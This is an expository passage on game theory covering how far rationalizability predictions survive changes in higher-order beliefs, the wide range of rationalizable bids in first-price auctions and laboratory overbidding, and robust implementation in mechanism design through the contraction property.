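Richness can be a strange assumption, as Penta (2013) illustrates with an auction in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*. Richness requires every possible bid to be dominant in some state, including bids that no sensible bidder would make. The players could then no longer take for granted that everyone knows the rules or prefers to pay less. An analyst may want to relax some common-knowledge assumptions but keep these two.

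Penta therefore starts only with the actions that are dominant in some state the analyst considers possible. He then adds each action that is the unique best reply to some conjecture over states and the actions already collected, and repeats this until he can add no more. The resulting actions are the *reachable* actions.

The conclusion of the structure theorem then holds for a reachable action that survives ICR if a suitable conjecture supports it. The *Erratum* to the paper clarifies that this conjecture may use only rival actions that meet the same condition for the rival types in question. If all actions are reachable, the original theorem applies in full.

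This can happen even if few actions are ever dominant. In Penta's example, two people each propose an amount of a public good, and society provides the average x of their proposals. Each person loses (θ − x)², and proposals and θ can each be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The only dominant proposals are 0 when θ is 0 and 1 when θ is 1. Suppose a player expects the other to propose 0. If she thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1/4, her best proposal is 1/4. If she is certain that θ is 1/4, her best proposal is 1/2. If she thinks θ is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1/2, her best proposal is 3/4. So all five proposals are reachable, and the analyst doesn't need to add any states.

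The objection still applies to the auction, where common knowledge of the rules may keep absurd bids unreachable. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that an analyst willing to impose common-knowledge restrictions may get sharper predictions. They expect an analysis like theirs to lead to Δ-rationalizability in that case.

The theorem also assumes that players have no information about payoffs that the perturbations must respect, so a firm in a perturbed model might be unsure of its own cost. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, calls this assumption unnatural in many settings and characterizes the robust predictions when players may have any kind of information about payoffs.

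### Is agreement at low orders the right measure?

Mathematicians call the theorem's notion of closeness the *product topology*. Weinstein and Yildiz defend it by arguing that analysts can observe only finitely many orders of beliefs, and that players probably work out only part of their hierarchies. The topology also agrees with ordinary continuity in models such as the investment game, where beliefs change gradually with the signals and the noise.

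This defense is weaker if the players' information comes from a known random process. In the first message game above, θ is 1.2 half the time, so the game as a whole is far from one in which θ is always 0.4. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) count a model as close only if it gives high prior probability to the original payoffs. Under their definition, some close models make staying out the only outcome at θ = 0.4, but no close model makes investing the only outcome there.

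A prior over models also helps the analyst. Suppose she gives probability 0.8 to common knowledge that θ is 0.4 and 0.1 to each message game. She then learns that player 1's beliefs agree with common knowledge through nine orders. This has probability 1/512 in either message game, so she becomes more than 99.9% sure of common knowledge and can reasonably apply a refinement. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge this limit on their result, which is meant for situations without a known earlier stage, where a prior is only a way to describe the players' present beliefs.

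Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, instead define closeness by behavior. For each game and action, they find the smallest ε such that the action survives elimination when players accept any action whose payoff is within ε of the best. Types converge in their *strategic topology* if this ε converges for every action in every finite game.

In the electronic mail game with a 1% chance of losing each message, a type who knows that the state is good must accept a payoff loss of at least about 0.51 to choose Risky, however many messages have gone through. Under common knowledge of the good state, that loss is zero. The types therefore don't approach common knowledge in the strategic topology as the number of messages grows. In this topology, some types with several surviving actions keep them after any small enough change in beliefs, so types with a single surviving action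 are no longer dense.

In *Uniform topologies on types*, Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) express a similar idea directly in terms of beliefs. Two types are close in their *uniform-weak topology* if their beliefs differ by no more than the same small amount at every order. Convergence in this topology implies convergence in the strategic topology, and the converse also holds if the limit is a type from a finite model.

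If the limit is common knowledge, closeness in this sense means *common p-belief* with p close to 1. A player p-believes something if she gives it probability at least p. She has common p-belief that the state is good if she p-believes that it is good, p-believes that it is good and that the other player p-believes it is good, and so on without end.

In the electronic mail game, common p-belief that the state is good is enough for Risky to survive elimination if p is high. Suppose each player with this belief expects the other to choose Risky if the other has it too. Risky earns 1 more than Safe if the state is good and the other player chooses Risky, and at worst 3 less otherwise. With p = 0.9, the expected payoff from Risky is therefore higher by at least 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. But no type in the message chain has common p-belief for p above 0.4975, because the earliest type that had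 it would assign probability 0.5025 to facing a still earlier type, who would not have it.

These stricter notions identify what an analyst would have to know, but they do not make it observable. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that nobody can check common p-belief without knowing the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs. The usual models have this problem too. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Jeffrey Ely and Marcin Pęski that for every type from a finite model, there is some game in which high-order beliefs can change behavior abruptly.

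*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) compares whole information structures before the players learn their types. Its definition of closeness requires both approximate common knowledge and similar beliefs at each order. If similarity in the strategic topology replaces similar beliefs at each order, approximate common knowledge no longer has to be required separately, because the strategic topology restricts beliefs at high orders enough.

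An analyst interested in only one game needs much less information. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) shows that for a fixed finite game, it is enough to describe each type by the sequence of action sets that remain after each round of elimination. With two actions, this sequence specifies only which action the type loses, if any, and in which round. In any finite game, a *finite automaton*, a device with finitely many internal states, can generate all the possible sequences. However, a type may lose an action arbitrarily late, so the difficulty in the electronic mail game remains.

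Fixing the game also makes finite models more useful. Dekel and colleagues show that finite types can approximate every type in the strategic topology, but finite types with a common prior cannot approximate every type. In their paper on direct representations, Gossner and Veiel prove that for a fixed game, finite common-prior models can approximate every joint distribution of θ and final ICR sets that any common-prior model produces.

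### When high-order beliefs hardly matter

Even without knowing the far end of the hierarchy, an analyst can make accurate predictions if players respond only weakly to one another. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, start with two firms that have no costs and face a price of θ minus total output. Firm i's best reply is half its expectation of θ minus half the output it expects from firm j. Substituting firm j's best reply, then firm i's again, and so on gives

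qᵢ = Eᵢ[θ]/2 − EᵢEⱼ[θ]/4 + EᵢEⱼEᵢ[θ]/8 − …,

where EᵢEⱼ[θ] is what firm i expects firm j to expect θ to be. Each further order has half the weight of the previous one.

We can build the same kind of chain as in the investment game. Type 0 thinks it is common knowledge that θ is 0, so it produces nothing. Every later type is certain that θ is 1 and that its rival is the type before it.

| Orders that match common knowledge of θ = 1 | Output |
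|---|---|
| **1** | 0.500 |
| **2** | 0.250 |
| **3** | 0.375 |
| **4** | 0.313 |
| **5** | 0.344 |
| **All** | 0.333 |

In the investment game, the starting type determined the action of every later type. Here its influence halves at every step.

The general result requires the slope condition in a form that allows for uncertainty. With beliefs about θ fixed, a player's best reply must move by at most b times the change in her beliefs about the others' actions, where b is below 1. If two types of a player share the first k orders of beliefs, their equilibrium actions then differ by at most

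bᵏ · D,

where D is the largest difference between any two equilibrium actions of one player.

The proof is by induction on the order of beliefs. If a player's first k orders of beliefs are fixed, changing her higher-order beliefs affects only what she believes about rivals whose first k − 1 orders are fixed. If those rivals' actions can change by at most some amount, her best reply changes by at most b times that amount.

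To predict an action to within ε, the analyst needs about log(D/ε)/log(1/b) orders of beliefs. With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, this means 7 orders if b is 1/2 and 44 if b is 0.9. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the number may be too high to be useful in practice.

The bound is consistent with the structure theorem. If best replies are unique and b is below 1, elimination leaves each type with one action, so there is no other surviving action to select by perturbing the type's beliefs.

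Suppose a player's best reply is her expectation of θ plus b times the action she expects from the other player. Her kth-order expectation of θ then has weight bᵏ⁻¹, so high orders can matter more than low ones if b is above 1. With b = 1.2, the tenth-order expectation has a weight of about 5.2, so an error of 0.1 in that order alone would shift the predicted action by about 0.5.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of equilibrium behavior to higher-order beliefs in nice games*, study games with intervals of actions and strictly concave payoffs, without assuming richness. They fix an equilibrium and a type, and find that a local version of ICR gives the actions that other types with the same low-order beliefs might take. In a quantity-setting market with many firms, an analyst cannot robustly rule out any output below a firm's monopoly output. Elimination left the same kind of range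 in the earlier three-firm market.

### Players who reason only so far

High-order beliefs affect only players who reason far enough to use them. In the electronic mail game, iterated elimination removes Risky for Row's type 50 only in round 100. If she stops reasoning after three rounds, she keeps both actions, as she would if the good state were common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz remark that if high-order beliefs have a large impact, the limits of people's reasoning matter at least as much as their incentives.

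A player who can reason without limit may still suspect that others cannot. Aviad Heifetz and Willemien Kets showed in 2018 that with even a slight suspicion of this kind, it is no longer true that nearly all types have a single rationalizable action. Some types have several, and so do all types close to them, even when players almost commonly believe that everyone reasons without limit.

In 2020, Fabrizio Germano, Jonathan Weinstein and Peio Zuazo-Garin studied doubts about rationality that may grow at higher orders. They found that remote beliefs can still overturn a prediction if players' confidence in one another's rationality stays above a certain threshold at every order, but not if that confidence falls to zero at high orders.

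The message game in which θ is 0.4 or −0.4 shows why there is a threshold. A player who knows that θ is 0.4 is certain to stay out only if she must give probability above 0.4 to the other player staying out. She gives probability 2/3 to facing the previous type, for whom elimination leaves only staying out. If she gives probability λ to that type following the elimination reasoning, and thinks he might otherwise invest, she must give probability at least 2λ/3 to the other player staying out. This lower bound is above 0.4 only if λ is above 0.6.

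With λ = 0.95 at every order, the chain continues forever and every type stays out. But if confidence starts at 0.95 and is multiplied by 0.95 at each further order, it drops below 0.6 at the tenth order. The chain then stops, and all later types keep both actions.

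## First-price auctions, where the range of bids stays wide

In the message games, the actions that survived depended on doubts far up the belief hierarchy. In first-price auctions, iterated elimination rules out some bids but leaves a wide range, even if everyone knows exactly how likely each value is.

In a *first-price auction*, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder gets the object and pays her own bid, and the losers pay nothing. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, worked out which bids survive. Their simplest case has two bidders, who care only about expected profit. Each knows her own value v and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the other. In the only Bayesian equilibrium, each bids half her value.

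### Bids above one's value

A bidder with value 0.5 who wins with a bid of 0.6 loses 0.1. But 0.6 is a best reply if she is certain that her rival will bid more, because she pays nothing. Her rival can justify his higher bid in the same way. Without a further assumption, every bid therefore survives elimination for every value.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi exclude such bids with a belief restriction. They assume common belief that each bidder expects any positive bid to have some chance of winning. A bidder with value v then expects to lose money by bidding above v, to earn nothing by bidding 0 or v, and to make a profit with any bid in between. Round one therefore leaves only the bids strictly between 0 and v.

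When bidders know their own values, the restriction has the same effect as removing all *weakly dominated* bids in round one. A bid is weakly dominated if some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better. The restriction has no further effect from round two onward, because every positive bid has some chance of winning against a rival who bids below his value.

### A ceiling that falls in each round

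Suppose a bidder knows that a rival with value s never bids above some ceiling B(s). The worst she can expect is that he always bids right at the ceiling. Under any other conjecture, each of her bids is at least as likely to win. Whatever she believes, she can therefore secure an expected profit of

S(v) = max over b of (v − b) · Pr(B(s) < b).

A bid of b earns her at most v − b, even if it is certain to win. If this payoff is less than S(v), the bid is never a best reply, so the new upper bound on her bids is v − S(v).

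After round one, B(s) = s, so a bid of b wins with probability at least b. The product (v − b)b is largest at b = v/2, where it equals v²/4, and the next ceiling is

v − v²/4.

A bidder with value 1, for example, can secure 0.25 by bidding 0.5, so she will not bid 0.76, which could earn her at most 0.24.

For round three, it is easier to let her choose the rival value s up to which she wants to be sure of winning. She must then bid s − s²/4, and she wins with probability at least s. With value 1, she can secure the maximum of s(1 − s + s²/4), which is 8/27 at s = 2/3. Her ceiling falls to 19/27, or about 0.704. Repeating the calculation for other values and rounds gives these ceilings:

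| After round | Value 0.25 | Value 0.5 | Value 0.75 | Value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| **2** | 0.234 | 0.438 | 0.609 | 0.750 |
| **3** | 0.234 | 0.433 | 0.592 | 0.704 |
| **4** | 0.234 | 0.433 | 0.591 | 0.694 |
| **Equilibrium bid** | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

Battigalli and Siniscalchi plot only the first four ceilings because later ones hardly differ from the fourth. For a bidder with value 1, the fifth round lowers the ceiling only to about 0.693.

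They also prove that every positive bid below the new ceiling survives the round. For example, a bidder with value 1 may bid 0.7 in round two if she expects rivals with values up to 0.7 to bid just under their values and all others to bid just under 0.7. She is then certain to win and earns 0.3. Her best lower bid, 0.5, would win half the time and earn her 0.25 on average.

If the bidders know only that the density of values is at least c everywhere, where c is below 1, the ceiling after round two is v − cv²/4. This is higher than before because a bidder may now believe that the remaining probability belongs to rivals with the highest value.

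### Why low bids survive

A bidder with value 1 does best to bid only 0.25 if she expects her rival to bid a quarter of his value. Her bid then wins for certain and earns 0.75. A lower bid b would win with probability 4b and earn 4b(1 − b), which is less.

A rival with value s may bid as little as s/4 because he expects her to bid a quarter of her value when it is at most s, and half of it when it is higher. His bid then wins with probability s and earns him 3s²/4 on average. To win more often, he would have to bid more than s/2, which would earn him at most s²/2 on average.

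Bids of a quarter and a half of one's value therefore survive every round, because each is a best reply to a conjecture that uses only such bids. Dekel and Wolinsky (2003) mention this example in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*. The same calculation works for any other fraction below one half, so every positive bid below the equilibrium bid survives.

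In the investment game, players with very high signals invest whatever they expect others to do, which leads others to invest in turn. A first-price auction has no bidders who must bid high whatever they expect others to do, so no similar chain raises the lowest bids.

### Why some bids above equilibrium survive

A bidder may bid more than the equilibrium amount because she expects her rivals to bid less than theirs. Suppose her value is 0.5, and she expects rivals with values up to 0.74 to bid just under half their value and all others to bid just under 0.37. All these bids are below the equilibrium, so they survive elimination. A bid of 0.37 wins for certain and earns her 0.13, while the equilibrium bid of 0.25 would win half the time and earn her 0.125 on average.

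This argument does not work for a bidder with value 1. If no rival bids more than half his value, she can win for certain by bidding 0.5 and has no reason to bid more. She bids 0.6 only if she thinks that a rival with a high value might bid nearly that much, which he might do because he thinks the same about her.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi extend both results to any number of bidders and to objects whose value to one bidder depends on what others know. A bidder's first ceiling is then the value she expects given her own signal. In this case they allow only conjectures in which rivals with higher signals bid more. Winning is then bad news about the object's value, because it means the other bidders received lower signals. Bidders who overlook this pay too much on average, which economists call the *winner's curse*. Without the restriction, a bidder could expect rivals with high signals to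 bid low, treat winning as good news, and bid above her expected value.

The wide range of bids also affects the seller's revenue. In a *second-price auction*, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the same assumptions leave each bidder with one choice, to bid her value. With two bidders and uniform values, the seller then receives 1/3 on average, the same as in the equilibrium of the first-price auction. But if first-price bidders may hold any beliefs consistent with elimination, average revenue can range from almost zero to about 0.52. The highest revenue requires both bidders to bid close to their ceilings.

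### Many bidders and a fixed list of bids

Adding bidders does not by itself narrow the range of bids that survive elimination. With n bidders and uniformly distributed values, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value, or 95% of it when there are 20 bidders. The upper limit on surviving bids is even higher, and every positive bid below that limit survives.

Dekel and Wolinsky reach the opposite conclusion for auctions in which bids and values must be multiples of some step d, such as tenths from 0 to 1. If there are enough bidders, each bidder with a positive value has a single surviving bid, one step below her value. The bidders need not agree on how likely each value is. The result holds, for example, if everyone knows that values are independent and that each possible value has at least some minimum probability.

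Elimination first removes bids at or above a bidder's value, starting from the top. Nobody can outbid a bid of 1, so it always has some chance of winning, and a bidder with a lower value who bids 1 risks a loss. Once nobody with a lower value bids 1, a bidder with value 1 prefers to bid 0.9, which can earn a profit. The same argument then applies to a bid of 0.9, and to lower bids in turn. Because there is a highest possible bid, Dekel and Wolinsky don't need to assume that every bid might win.

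Elimination next removes the low bids. Suppose 0.5 is the lowest surviving bid for value 1, and a bidder with that value faces 20 rivals who share it. If everyone bids 0.5, she wins with probability 1/21 and earns about 0.024 on average. A bid of 0.9 would win for certain and earn 0.1. If any of the 20 bids more than 0.5, her bid of 0.5 earns nothing, but a bid of 0.9 could still win. Bidding 0.5 can be better only when few rivals have value 1, which becomes very unlikely as the number of bidders grows. Elimination therefore removes 0.5 and, by the same argument, every other bid below 0.9. Bidders with value 0.9 can then win only if nobody has value 1, so the argument applies to them next, and so on down to the lowest values.

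The results differ because a finite list of bids has a lowest surviving bid, and a bidder who chooses it can at best tie with rivals who have the same value. If bids can be arbitrarily small, there is no lowest one, so however little she bids, she can expect to win outright because her rivals bid slightly less. Dekel and Wolinsky show that low bids survive even if the only permitted bids are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on without end.

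How many bidders are enough depends on the step. With values and bids of 0, 1/2 and 1, and all values equally likely, Dekel and Wolinsky's condition requires about 30 bidders, which they describe as a loose bound. A direct calculation shows that three are enough. Robles and Shimoji (2012), in *On Rationalizability and Beliefs in Discrete Private-Value First-Price Auctions*, give other conditions for a single surviving bid. When values are independent, these conditions require many bidders only if, for some value v, a bidder whose value is at most v is unlikely to have a value of exactly v.

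However, for a fixed number of bidders, an auction with very small steps between allowed bids behaves much like one with continuous bids. Battigalli and Siniscalchi think their wide range of bids is a good approximation for most experiments, which have few bidders and steps as small as a cent.

Cho (2005), in *Monotonicity and Rationalizability in a Large First Price Auction*, also finds that bids approach values as the number of bidders grows. He looks for rationalizable strategies among those in which a higher signal leads to a higher bid, and he does not need to assume that bidders are alike. This restriction alone cannot explain why his result differs from Battigalli and Siniscalchi's, because they also allow increasing conjectures and still find that every low bid survives.

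The range of bids also depends on the payment rule. Azrieli and Levin (2012), in *Dominance Solvability of Large k-Price Auctions*, study auctions in which the winner pays the third-highest bid or a lower-ranked one. With many bidders, two rounds of elimination bring bids close to values. Bids below a bidder's value are weakly dominated, because any additional wins from raising her bid to her value cost her at most that value. If many rivals bid at least their values, the price is probably high, so bidding above one's own value is likely to lead to a loss. In a first-price auction the first step fails, because a higher bid also raises the price when the bidder would have won anyway.

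### Overbidding in the laboratory

In first-price auction experiments where subjects know their own values, most persistently bid above the equilibrium for bidders who care only about expected profit. Battigalli and Siniscalchi also report that deviations from equilibrium are larger, as a share of value, for subjects with low values, and that different subjects follow different bidding rules.

The best-known explanation is risk aversion. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026) explains that a higher bid is more likely to win, so a bidder who dislikes risk will accept less profit to make one. But Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that the usual version of this theory leaves the first of these patterns largely unexplained. It also predicts bids below the equilibrium in third-price auctions, where subjects bid above it. Level-k models, which limit how many steps of reasoning bidders take, are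 another possible explanation, and *Going... going... wrong* (2021) tests them on first-price and all-pay auctions.

Another possible explanation, based on rationalizability, is that subjects hold different and often mistaken beliefs about each other. Experience corrects these beliefs slowly because bidders see at most what others bid, not the values behind those bids. The ceilings also fit the pattern for low values. In the two-bidder example, a subject with value 0.25 can exceed the equilibrium bid by up to about 43% of her value, and a subject with value 1 by only about 19%.

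Battigalli and Siniscalchi say their main results also hold for players who plan before learning their values, as subjects in an experiment can. Every positive bid below the equilibrium bid still survives, and so do some above it. This is their reply to the objection that type-by-type elimination may be too permissive for such subjects.

A more serious problem is that the theory allows underbidding just as it allows overbidding. A subject with value 1 may bid anything from just above 0 to about 0.69, and most of that range is below the equilibrium bid of 0.5. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that they don't explain why subjects mostly err upward or why those with medium or high values so rarely bid very little. They suggest adding a common belief that nobody bids below some minimum, which would barely change the upper limits on bids. That would fit the data better, but the minimum would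 come from the data rather than from reasoning about rationality. So elimination shows that rational, risk-neutral bidders may overbid, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Can bids refute the theory?

This loose prediction is hard to refute with low-value bidders, because at value 0.25 the ceiling excludes only about the top 6% of the bids below value. High-value bidders provide a better test. For example, someone who always bids 80% of her value stays within the limits at low values but exceeds the ceiling once her value is above about 0.71.

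Even that test depends on the assumption about risk. If a bidder's satisfaction is the square root of her profit, her ceiling at value 1 after round two is about 0.85 instead of 0.75. An analyst who allows for both risk aversion and mistaken beliefs can explain almost any bid below value. Some models narrow the range by assuming that bidders have information about actual bids. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) assumes that bidders know some statistics of the bid distribution and calculates the largest losses they risk by bidding too high or too low.

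In other trading games, similar assumptions give a precise prediction that experiments contradict. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, discuss a *takeover game*, where a buyer makes one offer for a company. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its value. Interim correlated rationalizability alone removes nothing, because the buyer may expect the seller to reject every offer. Cohen and Li therefore add a cautious first round, which keeps only best replies to conjectures that give every possibility some weight. The seller then accepts exactly the offers that exceed the company's value to her.

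Suppose the value is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. The seller accepts an offer of p only if the value is below p, and a buyer who accounts for this offers 20. In *cursed rationalizability*, the buyer correctly predicts how often the seller will accept but overlooks that acceptance means the value is below p. He treats the company as worth 45 to him, 1.5 times the average value of 30, and offers 27.5. If the range is instead 10 to 22, the buyer who accounts for acceptance still offers 20, while the cursed buyer offers only 17.

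In 1994, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman varied the range in this way, with a computer as the seller, and found errors in both directions. Cohen and Li conclude that the main results contradict cautious rationalizability but go in the direction predicted by their cursed version of it. Cursedness cannot explain overbidding by subjects who know their own values, because they can learn nothing from a rival's bid about what the object is worth to them.

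## Designing rules so that truthful reports are the only survivors

A seller who runs a first-price auction cannot predict her revenue from the bidders' rationality alone, because so many bids survive elimination. She could instead run a second-price auction, in which only one bid survives for each bidder who knows their own value. *Mechanism design* studies how a planner should choose the rules when the right outcome depends on what the participants privately know.

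In a *direct mechanism*, each participant reports her private information to a planner, who chooses the outcome that would be right if every report were true. Participants may lie, so the planner also sets payments that make lying unattractive.

The usual approach is to assume that the planner knows what participants believe about one another, and to look for payments that make truth-telling a Bayesian equilibrium. But the same rules may have other equilibria in which people lie, and a real planner rarely knows the participants' beliefs. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the work on unknown beliefs to Wilson's critique that rules should not depend on facts that everyone knows in the planner's model but may not know in reality.

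In *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) use iterated elimination to deal with both problems. They call a planner's goal *robustly implementable* if some mechanism produces the right outcome for every combination of messages that survives elimination with unrestricted beliefs. This is the same as requiring every Bayesian equilibrium to produce the right outcome, whatever the participants believe.

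### A public good with interdependent values

In their main example, I people decide how much of a public good to provide. It could be a flood barrier, where each person has made her own survey of the risk. Person i's signal θᵢ is between 0 and 1, and each unit of the good is worth

vᵢ = θᵢ + γ · (sum of the others' signals)

to her. Values are interdependent when γ is not zero, because her neighbors' surveys then affect what the barrier is worth to her.

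Providing x units costs x²/2, so the marginal cost is x and the best amount equals the sum of everyone's valuations. Each person's signal has weight 1 in their own valuation and weight γ in the valuation of each of the other I − 1 people, so this sum is K times the total of the signals, where K = 1 + γ(I − 1). If there are three people, γ = 0.3, and the signals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then K is 1.6 and the best amount is 2.4.

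The planner sees only the reports rᵢ. She provides K times their total and charges person i

K · (rᵢ²/2 + γ · rᵢ · sum of the others' reports).

If person i raises her report slightly, she gets K extra units of the good for each unit of the increase, and each is worth vᵢ to her. Her payment rises at the rate K · (rᵢ + γ · sum of the others' reports). She should therefore raise her report until the valuation implied by all the reports equals her true valuation. Rearranged, her best reply is

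rᵢ = θᵢ + γ · (sum of θⱼ − rⱼ over the others).

If the others tell the truth, the last term is zero and she should tell the truth too, whatever their signals are. Rules with this property are *ex post incentive compatible*. This holds here for every positive γ, so truth-telling is always an equilibrium. But if γ is 0.3 and she expects two others to underreport by 0.2 each, she overreports by 0.12.

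Apart from the sign of γ, this best reply has the same form as in Bergemann and Morris's n-player game, where elimination could leave a single action. As in that game, each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ(I − 1), so after k rounds reports are within

(γ(I − 1))ᵏ

of the truth. With three people, the margins are as follows.

| After round | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.45 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
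| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **2** | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1 |
| **3** | 0.216 | 0.729 | 1 |

If γ is below 1/(I − 1), where I is the number of people, only truthful reports survive every round of elimination. This threshold is 0.5 for three people and 0.1 for eleven.

### Why more elaborate rules do not help

Bergemann and Morris show that when γ is too high, no other mechanism will work either. Suppose there are three people and γ is 0.5. A person with signal 0.2 may be certain that both others have signal 0.8, which makes each unit worth 0.2 + 0.5 · 1.6 = 1 to her. If her signal were 0.9, she might be certain that both others had signal 0.1, and each unit would again be worth 1. Whatever her signal, she could hold a belief about the others' signals that makes each unit worth 1 to her.

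With these beliefs, her signal has no effect on what she wants. In any mechanism, at least one message then survives for every signal she could have, and it is the same message each time. If everyone sends such a message, the planner learns nothing and provides the same amount whatever the signals are. When γ is 0.3, these beliefs are impossible for some signals, because a person with signal 0 would have to believe that the others' signals averaged about 1.33, which is above the maximum.

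### The contraction property

The general result covers problems in which all the signals affect a person's preferences through a single number hᵢ, such as the valuation vᵢ. It also requires that her preference between any two outcomes switch at most once as hᵢ rises.

Take any collection of possible reports that includes the truth for every signal and at least one lie. The *contraction property* requires that for some person with signal θᵢ and some lie rᵢ in the collection,

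θᵢ − rᵢ has the same sign as hᵢ(true signals) − hᵢ(reports),

whatever the others' signals are and whichever of their possible reports they send. In other words, the others' lies can never outweigh hers. If she has reported too little, her true valuation is then certain to be above the reported one, and she would gain by reporting slightly more. Her lie is not a best reply, so another round removes it. No collection that contains a lie can survive every round.

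Bergemann and Morris prove that the contraction property is sufficient for robust implementation if truth-telling is also strictly better than any lie when the others are truthful. Both conditions are also necessary if each person's signal affects the outcome for at least some signals of the others. This necessity result holds for all mechanisms with well-behaved message sets, so a planner who knows nothing about beliefs gains nothing by asking for more than the signals.

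People can differ in how much weight they give one another's signals. Suppose person 1 gives weight 2 to person 2's signal, and he gives weight 0.3 to hers. Her margin is then at most twice his from the round before, and his is at most 0.3 times hers. Every two rounds, each margin shrinks to at most 0.6 times its previous size, so only truth-telling survives, even though she gives his signal more weight than her own. For any number of people, Bergemann and Morris put the sizes of these weights in a matrix with zeros on the diagonal. The contraction property holds exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. In this example, that eigenvalue is the square root of 0.6, about 0.77.

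The property fails when γ is 1, even though everyone then values the good equally and has no conflict of interest. Two partners may each exaggerate because they expect the other to understate, and they end up with too much of the good.

Such mistakes happen only when the partners have conflicting beliefs. Bergemann and Morris report that for γ between 0 and 1, every equilibrium with a common prior gives the right outcome, even where the contraction property fails. When γ is negative, a common prior doesn't help, because lies are strategic complements. A person who expects others to exaggerate wants to exaggerate too, so the highest surviving reports form an equilibrium, as in Milgrom and Roberts's theorem. For positive γ, then, a planner needs the contraction property only to guard against beliefs that no common prior could produce.

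### Using limited knowledge of beliefs

Interdependent values often arise because each signal is evidence about something that matters to everyone. To calculate γ from such evidence, people must know how the signals are distributed, and it seems wasteful for the planner to ignore that knowledge.

Ollár and Penta (2014), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, design payments that use this knowledge. They apply Δ-rationalizability, in which conjectures must satisfy commonly believed restrictions. They start from the idea that strongly interdependent valuations cause trouble only if they lead to strongly interdependent reports. Through the payments, the planner can change how much one person's best report depends on the others' reports, even though she cannot change the valuations.

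We can apply their method to the public good with three people and γ = 0.8. The margin of error would be multiplied by 1.6 in each round, so elimination removes nothing. Now suppose it is common belief that each person expects the other two signals to add up to 1 on average, whatever her own signal is. In the payment formula, the planner replaces the sum of the others' reports with 1. Person i then pays

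K · (rᵢ²/2 + 0.8 · rᵢ).

Raising her report now costs her K · (rᵢ + 0.8) per unit of the increase. The extra units of the good are worth K · (θᵢ + 0.8) to her on average. Her best report is therefore θᵢ, whatever she expects the others to report, so one round of elimination removes every untruthful report.

Ollár and Penta describe such a change as two additions to the original payments. The planner compensates each person for the effect of the others' reports on her incentives, then charges her a fee equal to the compensation she should expect given her own report. The compensation makes her best report depend less on what the others report, and the fee restores her incentive to tell the truth.

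The planner doesn't have to remove the link completely. If she replaced only half of the others' reports in the formula, the margin would be multiplied by 0.8 in each round, and only truthful reports would survive after many rounds.

This method needs only the average of the signals, which a planner could estimate from earlier uses of the mechanism. But truth-telling now depends on that average being right. A person who expects the others' signals to add up to 1.2 would report 0.16 too much, even if she were sure the others were truthful. Under the original payments, she would have told the truth in that case.

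Even less information can be enough when signals come from identical but unknown distributions, a case Ollár and Penta study in *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*. Each person expects any two of the others' signals to be equal on average, so the planner can swap one of their reports for another in the payment formula without making truthful reporting less attractive.

Suppose Ann and Ben each give weight 0.25 to each of the other two signals, while Carl gives weight 2 to each of theirs. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.13, so the original payments fail. The planner can shift weights so that Ann's best report depends only on Ben's, and Ben's only on Ann's, each with a weight of 0.5. Their margins then halve in every round. Carl's margin is at most four times theirs from the round before, so it shrinks to zero too. With any number of participants, whether this works is determined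 by how strongly the two least sensitive people depend on others.

### When several outcomes are acceptable

So far the planner has wanted exactly one outcome for each combination of signals. *Rationalizable Incentives* (Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano, 2025) studies planners who accept several outcomes. It uses ICR, which takes each type's beliefs as given. Every combination of surviving messages must lead to an acceptable outcome, and every rule that always selects an acceptable outcome must be a possible result.

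The usual approach requires truth-telling to be an equilibrium under each acceptable rule. Kunimoto and colleagues show that a weaker condition, *setwise incentive compatibility*, is necessary. If the others report truthfully, each person must have some acceptable rule, which may differ from person to person, under which telling the truth is at least as good for her as any lie under any acceptable rule.

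Private information limits what such rules can achieve in trade. Suppose a buyer privately knows what an object is worth to him and a seller privately knows her cost. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no rule can ensure trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, leave neither side worse off on average, and make truth-telling an equilibrium. If the price depends on the reports, at least one side usually gains by misreporting.

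Suppose the planner accepts any price between the cost and the value. The buyer's favorite rule sets the price equal to the seller's reported cost. The buyer has no reason to lie under this rule, because his report doesn't affect the price. The seller's favorite rule sets the price equal to the buyer's reported value, so she has no reason to lie under that rule. If the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.3, the buyer hopes to pay 0.3 and the seller hopes to receive 0.8.

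In the mechanism, each trader reports a value or cost, names an acceptable rule and chooses a number from 0 to 1. If they name the same rule, it applies. Otherwise, the rule named by the trader with the highest number below 1 applies, and a default rule applies if there is no single winner.

A trader who lies can always do better by telling the truth, naming his favorite rule, and choosing a number so close to 1 that he is almost sure to win. One round of elimination therefore removes every false report, but none of the rules or numbers. The buyer may still name a rule he dislikes if he expects the seller to name the buyer's favorite rule with a higher number. The planner can rely on truthful reports, and hence on an acceptable outcome, but cannot predict the price.

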